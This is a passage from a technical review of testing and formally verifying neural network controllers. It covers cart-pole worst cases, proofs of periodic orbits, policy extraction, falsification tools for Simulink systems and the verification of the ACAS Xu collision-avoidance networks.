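The article's table of worst cases has a column headed as reward, but it lists the penalty with its sign reversed, so large negative entries are bad. With the penalty's own sign restored, the worst totals over 2,000 steps were:

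| Controller | Explicit, 0.01 s | Semi-implicit, 0.01 s | Explicit, 0.005 s | Semi-implicit, 0.005 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −227 | −307 | 1,182 | 396,075 |
| 25-neuron copy | 521 | 2,684,697 | 2,344 | 798,442 |
| Copied formula | 29,878 | 41,447 | 8,694 | 11,204 |

A pole that stood upright on a stationary cart for the whole trial would have a penalty of −2,000. At the training step size, the deep network balanced the pole even in its worst cases. With semi-implicit Euler and half the step size, the network's worst penalty averaged 198 per step. If most of this penalty came from the cart, the cart's typical speed was about 20 metres per second, on a track that extends 2.4 metres each way.

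This did not show in the mean return. In the same simulator, the deep network averaged 761 out of a possible 1,000 over 100 trials, with a standard deviation of only 18.

The 25-neuron copy's penalties did vary enough to suggest a failure. Under semi-implicit Euler at the training step size, they averaged 1,413, with a standard deviation of 9,670. One trial with a penalty of about 97,000 among 99 ordinary ones would produce almost exactly these figures.

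Cyranka and colleagues conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. Most of their results support this, but in the last column the deep network's worst case is 35 times as bad as the formula's. The study also tested only one deep network per task, and the controllers differ in how the team made them as well as in size.

### Proving that an orbit exists

Over thousands of steps, a computer's rounding errors could make a trajectory that eventually settles look as if it repeats forever. Interval arithmetic ruled this out. Each interval is very narrow, since it only has to contain the rounding error, whereas an interval in the two-neuron example covered a wide range of control errors. For a persistent solution of limited length, the program runs the whole simulation with intervals and checks that they stay away from the target.

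The intervals widen from step to step, which mathematicians call the wrapping effect. One proof over 1,000 steps needed numbers with 163 binary digits, while ordinary software uses 53.

No simulation can run forever, so periodic orbits need a different proof. Suppose the simulator turns a state x into g(x) one step later. An orbit of m steps consists of states x₁ to xₘ that satisfy

x₂ = g(x₁), x₃ = g(x₂), …, x₁ = g(xₘ)

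For a spinning pendulum, the last equation also accounts for the full turn. Let X be the list of states and G(X) the list of differences between the two sides of each equation. G(X) is zero exactly when X is a true orbit. For the 28-step spin, X contains 56 numbers, an angle and a speed for each step.

The search supplies an approximate orbit X̄, for which G is nearly zero. The proof then uses a map similar to Newton's method for solving equations:

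T(X) = X − A · G(X)

A is a matrix that approximately inverts the derivative of G. If A is invertible, any X that T leaves unchanged must have G(X) = 0. To show that such an X exists, the program computes three bounds:

- Y, the furthest that T can move X̄.
- Z₀, the error in A as an inverse at X̄.
- Z₂, the most that A times the derivative of G can change within a distance r* of X̄.

Within that distance, T multiplies the gap between any two points by at most Z₀ + Z₂. If this sum is below 1, T is a contraction, a map that always brings points closer together. A point at distance r from X̄ lands at most Y + (Z₀ + Z₂) · r from X̄, which is no more than r if

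r ≥ Y / (1 − Z₀ − Z₂)

If the right-hand side is no larger than r*, T maps a small ball around X̄ into itself and contracts it. By Banach's fixed point theorem, T then leaves exactly one point in the ball unchanged, and that point is the true orbit.

The same method can prove that x² = 2 has a solution near 1.4. Take G(x) = x² − 2, A = 0.36 and r* = 0.1. The derivative of G at 1.4 is 2.8, so the bounds are

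Y = 0.36 × |1.96 − 2| = 0.0144

Z₀ = |1 − 0.36 × 2.8| = 0.008

Z₂ = 0.36 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.072

The last two add up to 0.08, and 0.0144 / 0.92 is about 0.0157, so a true solution lies within 0.0157 of 1.4. The square root of 2 is 0.0142 away, but the proof does not require this value.

The team's program computes the three bounds with interval arithmetic, so rounding errors cannot invalidate them. Each equation covers a single step, which greatly reduces the wrapping effect. The theorem also requires G to be smooth, but ReLU neurons and torque limits have corners. The program stops with an error if an interval contains a corner, so a completed calculation also proves that there are no corners nearby.

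### What the proofs cover for the deep network

Cyranka and colleagues proved that periodic orbits exist for the deep cart-pole network under both methods. The proofs treat the step size as another unknown, so the step sizes are not exactly 0.01 and 0.005 seconds, but they are within 2 percent of those values. The researchers believe these are the first proofs of a periodic orbit for a deep network controller.

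In these mild orbits, the network keeps the pole up but never brings it fully to rest. The pole rocks by at most 3.0 to 3.5 degrees from upright, about once every 0.7 seconds, and the average penalty is about −0.9 per step, compared with −1 for perfect balance.

The team could not prove the runaway because the cart-pole network has hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, and over 2,000 steps the intervals became too wide to bound the penalty. The figure of 396,075 comes from ordinary simulation. For the copied formula, they proved penalties of about 26,700 and 37,700 at the training step size. The theorem in the article gives values ten times as large, apparently by mistake, since the detailed results and a figure caption both give the smaller ones.

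### A decision tree that exposed asymmetry

Engineers can also inspect a controller through a simplified copy. They record the controller's commands for many inputs, fit something readable to them, such as a formula or a decision tree, and look for defects in the result. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) does this for a policy that balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. That policy was a table computed from a simplified model of the task, but the method also works for neural networks because it uses only the controller's inputs and outputs.

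A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the cart's speed is below 0.5, and ends in an action. At each branch, the algorithm picks the test that best separates the states where the policy pushes left from those where it pushes right. It measures the mixture by 1 − p² − q², where p and q are the shares of the two actions. An even mixture scores 0.5. If a test splits it into two equal groups, one 90 percent left and the other 90 percent right, each group scores 0.18.

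Few recorded states satisfy all the conditions leading to a split deep in a tree, so Bastani and colleagues generate new states that do and query the original policy on them. They use 200 samples for each split in the cart-pole tree.

The original policy had a return of 200, the usual maximum for this task. But the 15-node tree's action depended on the cart's position along the track, although the physics of balancing is the same everywhere. The tree also treated left and right differently.

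Bastani and colleagues suggest that both came from the starting states. The simulation always began with the cart in a similar place, so position and speed were closely related, and the policy could use either to choose its action. The pole usually fell to the left first, so a policy could earn a high return by handling mainly leftward falls. If they are right, the policy might do worse from a different starting position or when the pole falls to the right. They did not report testing this. Dependence on position can also be legitimate, because a cart on a short track has to turn back before the end.

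The original policy had the same oddities as the tree. In a study with 46 graduate students, the cart-pole questions were about these symmetries and the action in a given state, and all the answers read off the tree matched the policy's real behaviour.

### An on-off policy that a smooth copy blurred

A simplified copy of a network can also be informative when it fails. In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) trained networks on several simulated tasks and copied each network with cubic polynomials. In one task, the network rotates a cylinder in a flowing fluid to reduce drag, using only the lift force and its rate of change as inputs.

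Because the network had two inputs, the team could plot its command as a map. The network was almost purely an on-off controller. It commanded the fastest rotation in one direction or the other nearly everywhere, with only a thin curved strip of weaker commands between the two. A polynomial is smooth and cannot change so abruptly, so the copy had a much wider strip of weak commands. The copy reduced the drag by 3.7 percent, compared with 8.7 percent for the network. An engineer who had only the polynomial would have concluded that the network used weak commands more often than it did.

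The learned reward may have contributed to the on-off behaviour. The network could not observe the drag, so Zolman and colleagues trained it on an estimated reward. In that estimate, strong rotation greatly enlarged the region of low predicted drag. On-off control gave the fastest motions in Jack's robot arm, so it is not always a defect, but constant switching between extremes can wear out an actuator.

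On cart-pole swing-up, a polynomial with at most 55 coefficients closely matched a network of 4,674 parameters. The polynomial's commands were smoother and more consistent, and it did better than the network where the network had overfitted to one trajectory. This is useful if the polynomial replaces the network, but it is a drawback for inspecting the network, because the polynomial does not reproduce the fault.

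### Checking a suspected defect on the original

The main objection to this method is that a defect in the copy may not exist in the network. Cyranka and colleagues proved that both re-tuned pendulum formulas have endless spinning orbits, one formula even in the training simulator, but their search found none for the deep network from which the formulas came.

Re-tuning makes the problem worse because it changes the formula's constants to raise the return, without regard to whether the commands still match the network's. A formula fitted only to the deep pendulum network's commands had a mean return of −1,061, while the re-tuned formulas scored −165 and −207.

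The cart-pole formulas could also mislead an engineer about whether the deep network responds to the cart. All three that the team lists contain only the pole's angle and turning speed, so they cannot react to a runaway cart. The network probably does respond to the cart, since it kept the cart under control at the training step size.

To guard against such errors, engineers can first measure how often the copy and the network agree, because a copy can succeed at the task without matching the network closely. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (Dhebar, Deb and colleagues, 2020) describes a copy of a policy that drives an underpowered car up a hill. The copy chose a different action from the policy in about 8.1 percent of states but still reached the goal in 99.8 percent of trials. In one region of the plot, the policy's three actions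 were too thoroughly mixed for a simple rule to follow. Agreement can therefore be much lower in one region than the overall 92 percent, so engineers should measure it separately for large errors and unusual states.

Comparing several copies of a controller can also help show where a copy is unreliable. Zolman and colleagues fit 20 polynomials to different samples of the data and calculate how much the polynomials disagree at each input. In the cylinder task, the copy performed badly after it entered regions of high disagreement. Low disagreement is weaker evidence that a copy is accurate, because 20 smooth polynomials can all miss the same jump. Copies in the form of trees also vary. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one medical classifier, and on average only 67 percent of the corresponding nodes were identical, even with 20,000 samples per split.

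The second safeguard is to test each suspected defect on the original network, which usually takes only a few evaluations. To test for left-right asymmetry, an engineer feeds the network a state and its mirror image, with every position, angle and speed reversed, and checks that the commands are equal and opposite. To test whether the network ignores the cart, the engineer varies the cart's position and speed and checks whether the command changes. To test for a spinning orbit, the engineer can start the pendulum from a state on the copy's orbit and see whether it settles under the original network's control.

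These tests can check whether the network shares a defect seen in the copy, but they miss any defect that the copy lacks. With semi-implicit Euler at half the step size, the worst start for the copied cart-pole formula had a penalty of 11,204, far below the 396,075 for the deep network's worst start, so only a search on the network itself could have shown how badly it could fail.

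## Simulated systems in which a network replaced the original controller

Cyranka and colleagues looked for failures by adding up a penalty over a whole trial. Engineers in industry more often work from written requirements, such as that a car must keep a safe distance from the one ahead throughout a 50-second drive. The same requirement applies to a classical controller and to the network that replaces it.

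In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) compared classical and neural network controllers in nine simulated systems, from a parking assistant to a wind turbine. The models run in Simulink, a program for building simulations out of connected blocks. Each came with a classical controller, and the team used reinforcement learning to train one to four networks as alternative replacements, 23 in all. They looked for failures using falsification, in which an optimiser searches for a scenario that breaks a stated requirement.

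### Turning a requirement into a score

The engineer first writes the requirement as a formula over time. In signal temporal logic, the usual notation, "x stays within 6 for ten seconds" becomes

G[0,10] (|x| ≤ 6)

where G, short for "globally", means at every moment of the interval. Any simulated run then gets a score:

score = smallest value of 6 − |x(t)| for t from 0 to 10

A run in which x peaks at 4 scores 2, and one in which it peaks at 7 scores −1. The score is negative when the run breaks the requirement, and its size is the margin by which the run meets or breaks it. If a condition only has to hold at some time in the interval, the score is the largest value instead of the smallest. The score for "A and B" is the smaller of the two scores, and "not A" reverses the sign of A's score.

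Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds. The search varies seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds. With full throttle for the first three throttle settings and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20 seconds and scores 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2 and scores −0.2, so this input is a counterexample. A pass-or-fail test would give the first run the same result as a run in which the car never moved. The score shows how close each run came to the limit, so a search can continue from inputs that nearly break it.

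The optimiser searches for inputs that lower the score. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated annealing, a common choice. The program simulates a random input, changes the input slightly and simulates it again. It keeps the new input if the score is lower. If the score is higher by Δ, it keeps the new input with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. For a rise of 0.5, that probability is 61 percent at T = 1 but less than 1 percent at T = 0.1. The search ends when a score is negative or the budget runs out.

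### The false limit in a closed loop

The two-neuron controller, whose command never exceeds 3 in size, makes a good test case. Suppose it has to hold x at zero on a plant whose rate of change is the command plus a disturbance:

dx/dt = u + d

The error is −x. Both x and time start at zero, the test lasts ten seconds, and x must stay within 6. The reference controller commands −x, up to the actuator's limit of 10.

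With a constant disturbance of 2, x settles near 2 under either controller, and both score about 4. The error never reaches 3, so the false limit has no effect.

With a disturbance of 4, the reference lets x rise until its command cancels the disturbance, near x = 4, and scores about 2. The network behaves identically until x reaches 3, after about 1.4 seconds. Its command then stays at −3, so x climbs by 4 − 3 = 1 per second for the remaining 8.6 seconds and ends at about 11.6, for a score of −5.6.

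At an error of 4, the network's command is only 1 too small. This looks minor on a response curve, but on this plant the shortfall adds up for as long as the disturbance lasts. Because x passes 6 only after 4.4 seconds, a four-second test would have ended with a positive score of 0.4.

An optimiser that varies the disturbance would find this failure easily, because every increase in the disturbance lowers the network's score. The score falls from 6 to 3 as the disturbance rises from 0 to 3, then drops to −5.6 at a disturbance of 4. The network breaks the requirement at any constant disturbance above about 3.4, whereas the reference breaks it only above 6.

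### Results for the nine systems

Song and colleagues first ran every controller on 100 random inputs, then used four search methods to try to make it violate its main safety requirement. Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES came from a tool called Breach, and simulated annealing and SOAR, a method with restarts, came from another called S-TaLiRo. Each method made 30 attempts on each controller, with up to 300 simulations per attempt.

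| System | Safety requirement | Classical controller: successful attempts by the best search, out of 30 | Networks broken by at least one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep the safe distance for 50 s | 16 | 3 of 3 |
| Lane keeping | Error at most 0.85 for 15 s | 30 | 3 of 4 |
| Automatic parking | Error at most 1 for 12 s | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| Chemical reactor | Error at most 0.5 from 25 to 30 s | 30 | 0 of 3 |
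| Rocket landing | Error at most 0.5 from 14.8 to 15 s | At least 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Engine fuel control | Air-to-fuel ratio within 20% of target for 30 s | 11 | 2 of 3 |
| Wind turbine | Blade angle at most 14.2 from 30 to 630 s | 30 | 0 of 2 |
| Steam condenser | Pressure error at most 0.5 from 30 to 35 s | 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Water tank | Level error at most 0.2 in three one-second windows | 30 | 0 of 2 |

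The searches found failures in eight of the nine classical controllers and 11 of the 23 networks. These totals are a poor guide to which kind is safer, because some systems contributed four networks and others one, so the differences between systems are more informative. In the condenser and the water tank, the PID controllers briefly exceeded the permitted error, while the networks gave steadier commands. In parking, the searches found no failures in the classical controller, but both networks failed on the first simulation.

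Searching found failures that random testing had missed. The reactor's classical controller had done well on the random inputs. It had a low average error but a high maximum error. Each of the four search methods made it fail in at least 28 of 30 attempts, after 36 to 57 simulations on average.

The team also checked for controllers that stay safe by doing too little. The cruise-control car, for instance, had to reach a speed of at least 1 at some point, since a stationary car would never hit the one ahead. All the controllers did well on these requirements. A controller that outputs almost nothing would fail them, but one with a false limit at 60 percent throttle would easily pass.

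Each search failed to break at least one controller that another search broke. The searches disagreed most strikingly on the fuel system. PPO and A2C in the table are the reinforcement learning methods that produced the two networks.

| Search | Classical controller | PPO network | A2C network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, Nelder–Mead | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Breach, CMA-ES | 0 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
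| S-TaLiRo, simulated annealing | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| S-TaLiRo, SOAR | 11 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

An engineer who used only Breach would have concluded that the classical controller was safe and the networks were not, while one who used only S-TaLiRo would have concluded the opposite. Both would have been wrong, because a search that finds no violations does not show that a controller is safe. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that falsification is good at finding bugs but gives no guarantee when it finds none. The wind turbine may be another example. Song and colleagues rate its networks below the classical controller on the safety requirement in the random tests, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that none of the four searches found a violation in either network.

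### Stricter requirements and missing limit blocks

In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) used eight of these systems and ran S-TaLiRo's simulated annealing on three of them, the fuel system, the wind turbine and the condenser. They tested eight requirements, again with 30 attempts each. The search found violations of seven requirements with the classical controllers and five with the networks. On average, it succeeded in 26.25 of the 30 attempts with the classical controllers and 18.25 with the networks. A table in the same article gives eight and six violated requirements instead, so one set of counts must be wrong, but the classical controllers violated more requirements in both.

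Song and colleagues' searches found no failures in the condenser networks, whereas Yusuf and Gaaloul found failures in four networks, trained by different methods, in 24 to 29 of 30 attempts. The most likely reason is that Yusuf and Gaaloul set a stricter requirement. Song and colleagues allowed the pressure to be 0.5 above or below its target, while Yusuf and Gaaloul required it to stay between 87 and 87.5, a band half as wide. A failure count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact requirement.

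Both teams conclude that existing falsification tools work less well on neural controllers. Their figures also fit a simpler explanation, which is that some of the networks break the requirement less often. Yusuf and Gaaloul point out that S-TaLiRo needed 0.2 seconds to find a failure in the classical condenser controller and an average of 73.9 seconds to find one in the networks. But in Song and colleagues' experiments, this classical controller failed on the first simulation, so S-TaLiRo probably did no searching in those 0.2 seconds. A fairer test of the tools would be to plant a known defect, such as a false limit, in a network and count how often each tool finds it.

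The article mainly covers the structure of the models. The neural versions had 349 blocks on average and the classical ones 289, with more logic and discrete-time blocks. These counts are of little use for finding false limits, because they leave out whatever the network's weights contain. A more relevant follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026), examined 62 models, half of them with learned or fuzzy-logic controllers, and found that blocks that enforce limits had largely disappeared from this half. The 13 practitioners surveyed expected such blocks to be there.

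In a classical motor controller, a saturation block caps the current, and an inspector can open the block and read the limit. When a network replaces that part of the model, the cap may exist only in the network's weights, or not at all. The inspector can no longer tell from the diagram whether a limit is deliberate.

### Searches without a direction

An optimiser needs scores that change when it changes the input. In the automatic-transmission example, the score depends only on the first 20 of the 50 seconds. If the program joins the settings with straight lines, the last three throttle settings and the last brake setting do not affect those 20 seconds, so four of the ten numbers do not change the score.

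A false limit can cause the same problem. Suppose the disturbance in the closed-loop example is fixed at 3.2 and the search varies a constant sensor error s, so the controllers read x + s instead of x.

| Sensor error s | Reference's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 0 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |

For any sensor error from 3 to 10, the network's command is −3 throughout, and its score is 4.0. An optimiser that starts at 6 and tries 5.9 and 6.1 gets the same score both times, so the scores don't indicate that the failure lies at −2. Simulated annealing always accepts a change that leaves the score the same, because e⁰ = 1, so it moves at random until it leaves the flat region. With more inputs, that can take more steps than the search is allowed.

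One remedy is to count more than a lower score as progress in the search. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifAI, a tool for neural controllers that also keeps inputs that increase coverage, a measure of how much of the network's internal behaviour the tests have exercised. In the two-neuron network, the first input to turn on neuron B could count as progress even if the score stayed the same.

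Shi and colleagues address a different problem, the computation needed to run a network thousands of times. Their tool, Synthify, fits a program made of one or a few linear controllers to the network and runs its search on the program instead. On eight systems, its success rate was 83.5 percent higher than that of the established tool PSY-TaLiRo with the same number of trials. This search could miss a false limit, though. A single straight line fitted to ordinary errors would be u = −x, which scores 2 at a disturbance of 4, where the real network scores −5.6. The program would need a separate linear controller for large errors.

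Synthify also handles combined requirements. One of its test cars must keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay within 2 metres of the centre line. If the heading is 60 degrees off and the car is 1.5 metres from the line, the two margins are 30 and 0.5. The combined score is the smaller margin, 0.5, so small changes in the heading don't affect it. Synthify avoids this problem by choosing one requirement at a time, usually the most promising but sometimes a random one.

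Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model to choose the inputs. Besides past scores, the model receives the signal names and the time when the run came closest to failure. It needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools for 14 of 21 requirements in a standard competition set, and for six of them it usually succeeded on the first simulation. Names such as "throttle" and "speed" suggest an obvious first guess, but they would not help the model guess that a particular network stops at 3. An extreme input could still expose that limit.

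### Testing both controllers on the same scenario

Extreme inputs may create a scenario so harsh that no controller could cope. Running the reference controller on the same scenario helps distinguish a defect in the network from an unreasonable test. The last column below gives the best score any controller could achieve within the actuator's limit of 10.

| Constant disturbance | Reference's score | Network's score | Best possible score |
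|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | −5.6 | 6 |
| 7 | −1.0 | −34.8 | 6 |
| 12 | −20.4 | −84.4 | −14 |

At 4, the reference passes and the network fails, so the requirement is achievable and the network is at fault. At 12, the requirement is impossible, because even full command from the first instant leaves x drifting by 2 per second. At 7, both controllers fail, but a proportional controller with a gain of 2 would hold x near 3.5, so the failure of both controllers doesn't prove that a requirement is impossible.

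An engineer can search directly for scenarios that only the network fails. For each scenario, the program takes the smaller of two numbers, the reference's score and the negative of the network's score, and the optimiser searches for scenarios that increase this value. The value is positive only if the reference passes and the network fails. It is 2 at a disturbance of 4 and −1 at 7.

Song and colleagues tested every controller of a system on the same 100 random inputs. In each system, at least one controller met the safety requirement on all 100, so every random scenario could be handled safely. But their falsification runs searched for failures of each controller separately. Replaying every counterexample on the other controllers would have taken little computation and identified many of the failures that were specific to the networks.

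A paired run can also help locate the cause. When x passes 6 in the example, the network still commands −3, while the reference would command −6 in the same state. This difference points to the false limit.

Song and colleagues also ran the two controllers together. In the fuel system, no search made the system fail when it averaged the two commands or switched between them according to the situation. When it switched at random every second, it failed in 29 of 30 attempts under one of Breach's two searches and in all 30 under the other. In the closed-loop example, averaging would let x settle near 5 at a disturbance of 4, for a score of about 1. The network would still have the false limit, but the reference controller would supply enough of the missing command to meet the requirement.

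### Discarding safe scenarios before the search

Bounds can shrink the space a search has to cover. In the closed-loop example, a larger disturbance always pushes x further, so the highest and lowest scores for a range of disturbances occur at its two ends.

| Constant disturbance | Network's scores | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 6 down to 3 | Discard, since every case is safe |
| 3 to 6 | 3 down to −24.9 | Search |
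| 6 to 12 | All negative | None needed, since every case is a failure |

The first row is a proof, and it also holds if the disturbance varies during the run, provided it stays between 0 and 3.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies this idea to controllers written as ordinary code, with a neural network modelling the plant. One example is an engine controller with four branches, each with its own throttle formula. Over ten steps, the code can follow 4¹⁰ sequences of branches, about a million. RampoNN calculates the range of commands that each branch can produce, passes these ranges through the plant network and bounds the score for whole groups of sequences. It widens the bounds to allow for the plant network's errors. If the lowest possible score in a group is positive, RampoNN discards the group. S-TaLiRo then searches the sequences that remain uncertain.

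RampoNN reduced the time needed to find failures by up to 98.27 percent. S-TaLiRo alone found none of the failures that require long sequences within three hours. A version of RampoNN with ReLU networks did no better, because its bounds were too loose to discard much. RampoNN normally uses networks with polynomial activation functions, which gave much tighter bounds. To test a neural controller in the same way, RampoNN would also have to bound the controller's output at every step.

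Tsujio and colleagues then used RampoNN to repair the engine controller, which had to keep the speed below 100 mph or the engine below 4,300 rpm. The first version of the code had a single formula, and RampoNN found a failure in 40 seconds. The team added a safety branch for speeds above 80 mph, which removed that failure but created another in the transition to the new branch. RampoNN found it in about a minute. It ran for 17 minutes on the third version and found no failure. The bounds guarantee that the groups of sequences RampoNN discarded contain no failure, provided the plant network's error stays within the assumed limit. For the remaining sequences, the only evidence is that S-TaLiRo's random search did not find a failure.

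## Aircraft collision avoidance: from a table to a network

RampoNN's bounds and S-TaLiRo's search left part of a small engine controller unproved. Researchers have done more to close such gaps in aircraft collision avoidance, where they had an unusually complete reference, a table of the designers' preferred advice for 120 million situations.

The table belongs to a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, the prototype's horizontal part gives the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) one of five advisories about another aircraft (the intruder). "Clear of conflict" means the ownship need not turn. The other four are a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) to the left or right and a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

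The advisory depends on seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction as seen from the ownship, its heading relative to the ownship's, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For each listed combination of inputs, the table holds a score for each of the five advisories, and the system picks the advisory with the best score. If the exact combination isn't in the table, the system uses the nearest one that is.

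### Compressing the table

The designers computed the scores by dynamic programming, which works backwards from possible outcomes to score every action in every state. They then thinned the resulting table by a factor of 180, but it still took more than 2 GB. Certifying new computers for aircraft is slow and expensive, and Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, estimate that anything under 120 MB would fit the older ones already certified.

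A network with about 600,000 parameters, trained to reproduce the table's scores, took up 2.4 MB. It gave the same advisory as the table in 98 percent of the listed states and a different one in the remaining 2.4 million or so. Decision trees of up to 100 MB gave a different advisory from the table in more than 6 percent of the states.

Ordinary squared error was a poor training loss because the best two scores are often close together. If they are 10.0 and 9.8, a network that outputs 9.8 and 10.0 swaps the advisories, while one that outputs 10.2 and 9.6 keeps them in order. Squared error treats both networks alike because each score is off by 0.2. Julian and colleagues therefore added an extra penalty for scoring the best advisory too low or any other too high. The network preserved 90 to 94 percent of the table's turning advisories with the new loss, compared with 72 to 74 percent with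 plain squared error. Its overall accuracy of 98 percent still understates how often it was wrong about turns, presumably because "clear of conflict" is the right answer in most states.

The network took 50 times as long as looking up the table. The team solved this by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost, so each network needed only the other five inputs. Each had six hidden layers of 45 neurons and about 11,000 parameters. Running this set of networks was slightly faster than looking up the table.

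### Policy maps

A policy map is a top-down plot of a controller's advice. The ownship sits at the origin, and the colour of each point shows the advisory the ownship would receive if the intruder were there. The intruder's heading, both aircraft's speeds and the remaining inputs stay fixed. An inspector can compare the table's map with the network's to see where their advice differs.

In the maps that Julian and colleagues published, the table's regions and the network's have similar shapes. The table's borders are jagged because it jumps from one listed state to the next, and the network's are smooth. Some of the smoothing may be an improvement. In one simulated encounter, the network warned seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near-collision that the table did not.

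A map of a single score showed a more serious difference between the table and the networks. After a turning advisory, the table subtracts a penalty from the score for "clear of conflict" if straight flight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty appears on the map as a long, dark band with sharp edges, where the score drops from near zero to −15 or lower, even far from the ownship. The networks blurred the band, just as the smooth copy of the cylinder controller blurred its on-off commands, and fitting it also made their scores worse elsewhere. The team fixed this by removing the penalty from the training data and calculating it separately, using the positions and speeds of the aircraft.

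The new loss also encouraged the networks to exaggerate the gap between the best two scores, which interfered with how designers tune the system. They use score adjustments that are applied during flight, for example lowering "clear of conflict" after a strong turn so that the turn does not end too early. An adjustment of 0.3 changes the advisory if the best two scores differ by 0.2, but not if the gap has grown to 0.6. Julian and colleagues corrected this by applying the adjustments before deciding which advisory the loss should favour.

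After each change, 10 million encounters were simulated. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation. A reversal is when the system changes the direction of its turn.

| Version | Near mid-air collisions per 10 million encounters | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1,846 | 4.8% |
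| Penalty calculated separately | 1,564 | 4.4% |
| In-flight adjustments also used in training | 1,451 | 3.1% |

The first version of the network had 25 percent more near-collisions than the table, and the maps helped explain why. Julian and colleagues say the final version outperforms the table on everything except reversals. But it had only 21 fewer near-collisions, and if every simulated encounter counts equally, chance alone would typically move each total by almost 40.

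### Reluplex: a network as a list of constraints

Maps and simulations cover only a finite number of points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove properties over whole input regions, using an earlier set of 45 networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons. With these networks, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

Reluplex looks for an input that breaks the property. To check that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead, it searches for an input in that region that gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. The limits of the region and the condition that one score is lower than another are both linear inequalities. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, b for its input and f for its output, so the weighted sums that connect the layers are linear equations.

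Only the ReLU rule is nonlinear. As in the two-neuron example, each neuron is either on, with b ≥ 0 and f = b, or off, with b ≤ 0 and f = 0. Once every neuron has a fixed state, the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints, can find a solution or show that none exists. Since 300 neurons have far too many combinations of states to try, Reluplex starts with values that may violate the ReLU rule and corrects them one neuron at a time.

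Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that adds the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), to give y. They ask whether y can be at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. Every variable starts at zero.

1. Reluplex raises y to 0.5, the smallest permitted value.
2. The two outputs must add up to y, so it sets the first neuron's output to 0.5.
3. That neuron now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
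4. The input of the first neuron equals x, so x becomes 0.5.
5. The input of the second neuron equals −x, so it becomes −0.5. Its output is already zero, as the rule requires.

All constraints now hold, and x = 0.5 is an answer. Reluplex reached this answer without splitting the problem into separate on and off cases. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the limits on each variable as it works, and Katz and colleagues found that once about 10 percent of the neurons had a fixed state, these limits often determined the states of the rest.

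They tested ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Held for all | 11 hours |
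| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Time limit |
| Large vertical separation after weak left: only "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 each | Held | 83 hours |

The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable because the property was stricter than the system required. The networks are strongly biased toward their previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away.

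The failure after a weak left turn was a real defect, because the network's advice differed from the table's at the input that Reluplex found. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. Without the table, they would have found it harder to decide which of the two kinds of failure mattered.

Later tools were much faster than Reluplex. Wang, Pei and colleagues reported in 2018 that ReluVal, which splits inputs into intervals, was about 200 times faster on average. The collision avoidance networks later became a standard test for verification tools.

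### Comparing network and table region by region

Ten properties cover only the situations somebody thought to describe. With a table, engineers can write a property for every region where the advice is constant. Irfan, Julian and colleagues did this in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) for an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the variant for small drones. They trained 50 networks, each with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, which took up 792 kB in total. The networks gave the same advice as the table in 94.4 percent of its states.

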